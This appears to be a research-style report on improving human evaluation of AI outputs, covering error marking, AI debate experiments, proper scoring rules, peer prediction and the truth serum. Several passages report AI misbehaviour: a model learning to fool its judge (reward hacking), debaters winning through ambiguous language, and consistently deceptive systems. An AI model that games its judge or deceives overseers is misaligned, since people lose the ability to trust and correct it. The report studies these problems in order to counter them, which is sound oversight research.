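The tested outputs are old, and current models may sound equally assertive whether they are right or wrong. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found in 2025 that AI judges still favored assertive answers. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether tone could sometimes help evaluators, because people can partly judge a human expert's trustworthiness from how confidently and crisply they speak. RLHF could easily remove this signal by rewarding every answer that sounds trustworthy.

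### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Evaluators can also mark each error in a text and rate how serious it is. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who scores a translation is already looking for errors, so it is better to ask for the errors directly. They had professional translators mark errors while reading the whole document. Based on these marks, human translations ranked above machine translations, the reverse of the ranking based on crowdworkers' overall scores.

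Part of the change may be due to better-qualified evaluators who saw more context, as when the WMT translation competition switched to error marking. Even so, the reversal shows that a large set of human scores can produce the wrong winner if evaluators miss important errors.

Error marking needs weights too. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) counts a major error as 5 points, a minor one as 1 point and a minor punctuation error as 0.1. A translation that gets the dose of a medicine wrong therefore scores the same as one with five awkward phrases. A developer can change the weights later without having anyone reread the text, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

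According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), translators agree with each other more when they mark errors than when they give overall scores. But people can reach similar totals by marking different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same set of longer summaries. Their agreement was 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, when the marked passages only had to overlap, and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. A developer who trains a model on individual marks should probably collect them from several people.

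*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) estimates that crowdworkers need about 129 seconds to mark the errors in one short text and cost roughly $500 per 1,000 texts. An AI system did the same job for $3.60. Human marks may therefore be most useful for checking a sample of the AI's work.

### Two advisers who disagree

A rubric helps only if someone knows in advance what to look for. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI system points out what to look for. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth.

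In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters, many from a university debating team, could read the story and show the judges short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Some sessions used GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

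Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

People don't have strong opinions about a story they haven't read, so later studies chose subjects on which people already had views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

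The table shows how often human judges were right afterwards. In every study, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | 49% | 58% |

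Debate did better in four of the five comparisons. The exception may be because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. As a single adviser in that role, it fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for a person. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 was also a poor debater and often repeated quotations. A few months later, Khan and colleagues' more persuasive AI debaters produced the same advantage for debate as Michael and colleagues' human debaters.

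### How much does debate really add?

Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than it first appears. Their judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant gain. But there were two possible answers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the debate had only confused the judges into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which is too few to be very confident that 57.6% is better than guessing.

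Debate also helped some of Rahman and colleagues' judges more than others. People with mainstream views were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after hearing a single adviser. Skeptics were right 69% and 64% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit for people with mainstream views came from keeping answers that were already right. They were talked out of a right answer in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and 9% of sessions with a debate.

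These comparisons may overstate the benefit of debate because the single adviser was wrong half the time. A real AI system gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct, and on many questions that answer is usually right. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time. The half who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the model's own answer.

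Still, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong. Those questions matter most for oversight, because evaluators need help catching wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

Some people caught the model's mistakes by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work against a system that deceives consistently or sincerely believes something false. In a debate, an opponent can point out a consistent lie if the judge has evidence they can trust. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study had quotations that software had checked against the story. Without these quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story.

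### What judges do with a debate

Judges can also end a debate too soon. Michael and colleagues examined every wrong verdict in their human debates and found that in a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. The rules encouraged this by deducting points for every extra round. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had left out important evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least a second round, and another whenever the judge changes sides, so that an opponent can respond to whatever has just persuaded the judge. In earlier experiments, debates of only one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

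Letting judges question the debaters doesn't seem to help. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who could do so were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, which left 65% of the debated questions. A developer could use those verdicts for training and send the rest to experts.

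The UK AI Security Institute also asks in its agenda whether it helps to combine several judges' verdicts or let judges talk to each other first. When Carro and colleagues combined separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, groups were right 65% of the time after the debate, up from 46% before it. Discussion didn't help, as people who met in small groups were right 63% of the time before they talked and 62% afterwards. The researchers got the voting result by reanalysing verdicts they already had, so a new experiment should test it.

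### Training with an opponent

Debate might also stop a model from learning to fool its judge, the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. In ordinary training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the model's rewards kept rising. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Avoiding the decline matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

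Without a word limit, the critic learned to write long criticisms that won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful explanation. Human judges may have other weaknesses, and nobody has yet run this kind of training with people deciding the debates.

AI judges can't simply replace human judges in such tests. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate made one AI judge more accurate but lowered another's accuracy from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four kinds of oversight. For the same gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, debate worked best, but all four worked less well as that system became stronger.

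### Would a slightly different debate have the same winner?

Mathematicians have proved that certain forms of debate can expose a false claim even when a person judges only a few small points. These proofs treat the person's judgments as correct by definition, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which instead allows for human mistakes. The paper's guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often people carry out the check wrongly. A developer could estimate the rate of human mistakes by giving people checks with known results.

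Debaters can also shift the meaning of their words during a debate. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in early experiments at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination in which one side questions a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which meaning would be convenient. Humans can't be copied, so recent experiments with human debaters haven't tested this properly.

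The institute also wants to know whether small changes to a debate can change the verdict, and knows of no earlier work on this. Researchers could show different people the same debate with one quotation removed or the speakers in reverse order, then count how often the majority picks a different winner. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders, which balanced any advantage of speaking first across the study. But each person judged only one debate, so nobody knows how many would have decided differently if the other side had spoken first.

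## Can a format reward truthful answers?

An evaluator who finds an error in an AI system's answer may have to write an explanation or disagree with colleagues to report it, while clicking "correct" takes a second. A developer could pay for truthful verdicts. Payment can make verdicts more sincere, and it can also make people work harder to find out what is true, which may make their verdicts more accurate. The developer should know which of these effects it wants.

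The evaluator who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa is already sincere, so a payment helps only if it makes her look him up. Payment does sometimes lead people to put in more effort. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to work out which of two boxes was the "true" one. They could draw marbles from the true box as clues, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. People paid for choosing the right box did more of these tasks than people paid a flat fee, and the extra effort made their answers more accurate. But a bonus didn't reliably help the people who checked emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' study.

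### Why the Brier rule rewards honesty

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that a chatbot gave the right deadline for a tax return, and an expert will later check the answer. The developer asks her for the probability, q, that the chatbot was right. Paying her q dollars if it was right and 1 − q dollars if it was wrong would reward exaggeration. If she honestly reports 70%, she can expect to earn 0.7 × $0.70 + 0.3 × $0.30 = $0.58, but if she reports 100%, she can expect $0.70.

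A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's real probability gives the highest expected payment. The best known is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. In one common version, it pays

1 − (1 − q)² if the chatbot was right

1 − q² if the chatbot was wrong

If her real probability is p, her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

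Her report affects only the last term, (q − p)². This is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. For the evaluator who believes 70%, the payments are:

| Report | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Claiming to be certain would cost her 9 cents on average. But if answers like this one are right only 40% of the time and she doesn't know that, the rule still gives her a reason to report 70%. If she sees her payments over many items, she may learn that she is overconfident.

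The expert doesn't have to check every answer. As Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule still works if the truth becomes known only some of the time, because this reduces all the expected payments in the same proportion. A developer could check one answer in 20 and pay only for those, as long as evaluators can't guess which ones.

### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It scores a report q as ln(q) if the chatbot was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expected score is p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q equals p, so an honest report again has the highest expected score.

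This rule penalizes false certainty far more than the Brier rule does. An evaluator who believes 70% can expect a score of −0.61 if she reports 70% and −1.39 if she reports 99%. If she reports 100% and the chatbot was wrong, her loss is infinite. The Brier rule treats the last two reports almost the same, since if the chatbot was wrong, she earns 2 cents at 99% and nothing at 100%.

The logarithmic rule therefore seems better suited to questions such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, where a mistaken "100%" is much worse than a mistaken "99%". But a developer can't collect the infinite fine that the rule sets for a mistaken "100%", so the developer would have to limit reports to a range such as 1% to 99%.

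### When the payment distorts the choice

Developers often want both a verdict and a probability, but paying for the probability can distort the verdict. In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) study which questions avoid this problem.

Suppose an evaluator must pick the correct one of four answers and say how likely her pick is to be right. She thinks the answers have a 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of being correct. If the developer uses the Brier rule and pays her only for the accuracy of her probability, she can expect $0.76 for picking the first answer and reporting 40%, but $0.91 for picking the last and reporting 10%. She therefore earns more by choosing the answer she thinks is least likely to be correct. Adding a dollar for a correct pick solves the problem in this case, because she can then expect $1.16 for the first answer and $1.01 for the last.

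### Students who knew the right answer

The Brier rule rewards honesty only from people who want the highest average payment. Someone who dislikes risk might report 50% to be sure of 75 cents. In 2013 Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed the binarized scoring rule, which turns the payments into chances of winning a fixed prize. A report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the chatbot was right and a 51% chance if it was wrong. People who want the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however they feel about risk.

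*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students reported the probability that it was red. The screen had already shown them this probability, for example 2 in 10, so the researchers could count any other report as false. All students read that the most accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. Groups of about 60 then got different amounts of detail about the payment.

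| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also how the rule works, in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Also the exact chances for each report, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The same exact chances, without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Students who saw the exact chances of winning gave about twice as many false reports as those who only read that accuracy paid. Most of their false reports moved toward 50%. If a student knows that the probability of the red urn is 80% but reports 70%, the chance of winning falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Overall, the chance of winning the $8 falls by only one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. One student stayed at 50% "because you get a 75 percent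 chance of getting the $8 anyways".

Another group learned the chances only from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. With the ordinary Brier rule, showing the payments raised the rate of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

The students also made their own estimates after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. This is closer to the task of evaluating AI answers, because evaluators don't start with a known probability. When the draws pointed moderately toward one urn, students who saw the exact chances gave an estimate of exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students who didn't. A developer that explained its bonus in this much detail could make its evaluators look less sure than they are.

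### What to put in the instructions

Online studies also give little reason to use complicated payments. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule produced larger errors than asking people without a reward. It also took more time and effort, and people who were good with probabilities did no better with it. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between two such rules and a flat fee when people reported probabilities the researchers had given them. However, Healy and Kagel note in slides on how to elicit beliefs that unpaid answers are noisier and more often a default such as 50%.

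If a developer uses a scoring rule, Danz and colleagues' results suggest telling evaluators in one sentence that honest reports give them the best chance of a bonus, and giving the details to anyone who asks. Only one of the 60 students given the least detail asked for more. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution, since incentives are supposed to work because people understand them.

They suggest asking a simpler question instead. The developer could ask which of two answers is more likely to be correct and pay a bonus if the evaluator is right. If the question asks for a number, such as how many errors a program contains, the developer could pay if the evaluator's guess is close enough, as *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) did. The developer learns less from each answer, but evaluators can easily see why an honest answer gives them the best chance of being paid.

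### Paying for agreement

Often nobody can check later whether an answer was true, and the simplest substitute is to pay evaluators when they agree. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game on this idea in which two players described the same picture and scored if their words matched. Lehmann illustrates the drawback with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species should still type the less precise "lynx" to score, because the other player probably won't recognize the species.

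An evaluator who notices that a chatbot has invented a quotation is in the same position. If she expects most other evaluators to miss it, a bonus for agreeing with the majority pays her to keep quiet. Agreement would rise, and the developer might mistake this for better quality. Training a model on the verdicts would then fail to discourage it from inventing quotations.

Some developers instead pay a bonus when evaluators' verdicts match the developers' own labels. If the developers have carefully checked a fact, their label works as an answer key. For a question such as whether a joke is offensive, the bonus teaches evaluators to predict what the developers think. That is useful if evaluators only stand in for the developers, but it means the answers are no longer good evidence of what a community finds offensive. The prospect of losing work can have the same effect, so OpenAI's practice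 of screening InstructGPT applicants for agreement with its researchers may also have encouraged conformity.

Asking people to predict others' answers can work better if those others are experts. In a 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people made forecasts. Some were told that they would earn the most by predicting what a group of highly skilled forecasters had said. They were more accurate than people without such an incentive and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcome. Evaluators could similarly predict the verdict of a panel of doctors, but they would then have no reason to report anything they expected the doctors to miss.

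### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, also pays people according to what others say, but it can reward an honest minority view. It uses each verdict to predict what another evaluator will say.

Suppose Nora and Omar separately check AI-written programs for security flaws. The developer knows that 200 of every 1,000 programs have a flaw, and that each evaluator notices 40% of these flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound programs.

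1. Nora will see a flaw in 80 of the flawed programs and 40 of the sound ones. When she sees one, it is real in 80 of 120 cases, or 67%.
2. Omar will see a flaw in 34 of these 120 programs, or 28%. Among the 880 programs where Nora sees nothing, he will see a flaw in 86, or 10%.
3. The developer turns Nora's verdict into a forecast of Omar's. If she says "flaw", the forecast is that he will say "flaw" with a probability of 28%. If she says "no flaw", it is 10%.
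4. Omar gives his verdict, and the developer pays Nora for the accuracy of the forecast under the Brier rule.

When Nora sees a flaw, she believes there is a 28% chance that Omar will report one. She can therefore expect 80 cents for saying "flaw" and 76 cents for saying "no flaw". If the developer paid her simply for agreeing with Omar, she could expect more for saying "no flaw", since he will probably miss the flaw.

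The method relies on strong assumptions. The developer has to know all of these percentages, and Nora and Omar have to believe them too. Each must also expect the other to be honest.

If both say "no flaw" about every program without looking, they earn 99 cents each time, while honest work earns an average of 90 cents. Neither can then gain by switching to "flaw". Economists call such a stable pattern an equilibrium, and this one is uninformative because the verdicts don't depend on the programs.

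People do find such patterns. In 2014, Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers repeatedly play a simple version of this game, with the possible payments shown on the screen. According to Lehmann, the workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The setup favored fixed pay because cheating was easy and honesty took no effort. Later versions of peer prediction ask each person about several items to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. One version subtracts a penalty based on how often two people would agree on unrelated items, so those who always say "no flaw" earn nothing.

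### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the developer to know the percentages, called the Bayesian truth serum. Evaluators answer two questions:

1. Does this program have a flaw?
2. What percentage of the other evaluators will say that it does?

Suppose 100 evaluators check one of the flawed programs. Forty notice the flaw, and everyone makes the same predictions as Nora would.

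| Answer | Share who gave it | Their prediction for "flaw" | Average predicted share for this answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flaw" | 40% | 28% | 15% | ln(40/15) ≈ 1.0 |
| "No flaw" | 60% | 10% | 82% | ln(60/82) ≈ −0.3 |

The averages don't add up to 100% because the method uses geometric means. An answer gets a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Each evaluator gets a second score for how close her predictions came to the real shares.

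Honest answers are rewarded because people who see a flaw have a reason to think that others see it too. They therefore expect the answer "flaw" to be more common than the average prediction, since that average includes low predictions from people who saw no flaw. This again assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and answers honestly, and the original method needs a large group. The method also has uninformative equilibria. For example, if everyone says "no flaw" and predicts that everyone else will, all the predictions are perfect. Lehmann notes that the rewards in dishonest equilibria can be at least as high as in honest ones.

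Few experiments have tested the rule itself, because researchers usually tell participants only that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds it works well. In one 2013 experiment, people whose donations were hypothetical said they would give 77% of their earnings. People who really had to donate gave 44%, and those who read the statement about honesty said 47%. But the statement may be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the rule's other assumptions hold. Evaluators who found this out might stop trusting the developer.

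Most of these tests used games, surveys or forecasts instead of AI outputs. In Lehmann's review, two tests came closest to judging AI outputs. In a 2011 experiment, laypeople assessed the quality of content, and the statement about honesty made them more accurate than a proper scoring rule did. In a real course where students graded each other, a version of peer prediction slightly improved the quality of the grades. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use, mainly because people find them hard to understand.

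### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum's two questions can also help a developer decide which answer is right, even if the developer pays everyone a flat fee. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected almost everyone to agree. The people who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected to be in the minority. As a result, the correct answer, "no", got more votes than people had predicted on average.

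The rule also works for both kinds of program in the example above. When there is a flaw, 40% of evaluators report it, and the ordinary average of their predictions for that share is 17%, so the rule selects "flaw" even though most evaluators reported none. When there is no flaw, 5% report one and the average prediction is about 11%, so the rule selects "no flaw".

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close to an even split, which gave the rule little information. Majorities did especially badly on expensive art. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 artwork was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of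 the professionals did so only 10% of the time.

The rule fails if nobody notices the error, or if the people who notice it assume that everyone else has too. Someone can also manipulate the result by entering a low prediction for the answer they want to win. The rule makes no sense for questions about values. If 40% of people think chatbots should discuss religion and the average prediction is 17%, this shows that people underestimated support for that view, not that the 40% are right.

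### Weighting verdicts by confidence

Another way to give knowledgeable people more influence is to ask evaluators how sure they are. If their errors are independent and their stated confidence is accurate, each verdict should have a weight of ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence. A verdict with 90% confidence then gets a weight of 2.2, and one with 60% gets 0.41, so one evaluator who is 90% confident outweighs five who are 60% confident.

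Weighting votes by confidence works only if people who feel sure are right more often. In the Philadelphia question, both sides were about equally confident, and weighting didn't change the result. Prelec and colleagues also constructed two questions with the same votes and the same confidence but opposite right answers, which proves that no formula based only on votes and confidence can always succeed. On the 290 questions where they had measured confidence, the surprisingly popular rule made 24.2% fewer errors than weighted voting, which itself did better than a simple majority.

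Keeping only the verdicts of confident debate judges raised accuracy in Khan and colleagues' study, but nobody trained a model on those verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether weighting evaluators' verdicts by confidence improves training. It suggests giving less weight either to a person's hesitant verdicts or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. For the second method, a developer needs some items with known answers. If an evaluator is right only 60% of the time when she says she is 90% sure, the developer can treat her "90%" as 60%. Without this check, weighting by confidence gives overconfident people the most influence.

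### Low, high and best estimates

When the verdict is a number, the wording can reduce overconfidence without any payment. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 1,000 users will follow a piece of dangerous advice. It could ask for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the true number. People usually give ranges that are too narrow. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported that people do better when they answer separate questions:

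1. What number is so low that there is only a 10% chance the truth is below it?
2. What number is so high that there is only a 10% chance the truth is above it?
3. What is your best estimate, with the truth equally likely to be higher or lower?

A likely reason is that each question makes people search for different evidence. An evaluator might think of users who ignore the advice when asked for the low number, and of users who trust the chatbot completely when asked for the high number.

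Eyting and Schmidt (2021) compared asking people for several separate estimates with the usual method of asking them to assign probabilities to ready-made ranges. People answered the separate questions faster and found them easier, and their answers were more accurate when participants' beliefs differed. Both methods involved payment, so these differences came from the questions. The ready-made ranges also anchored people's answers, much as the range of hours influenced answers about television.

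A developer can check whether evaluators' 80% ranges reflect their uncertainty by counting how often the truth falls inside them, which should be about 80% of the time. The developer should also check how wide the ranges are, since someone who answers "0 to 1,000" every time will always be right.
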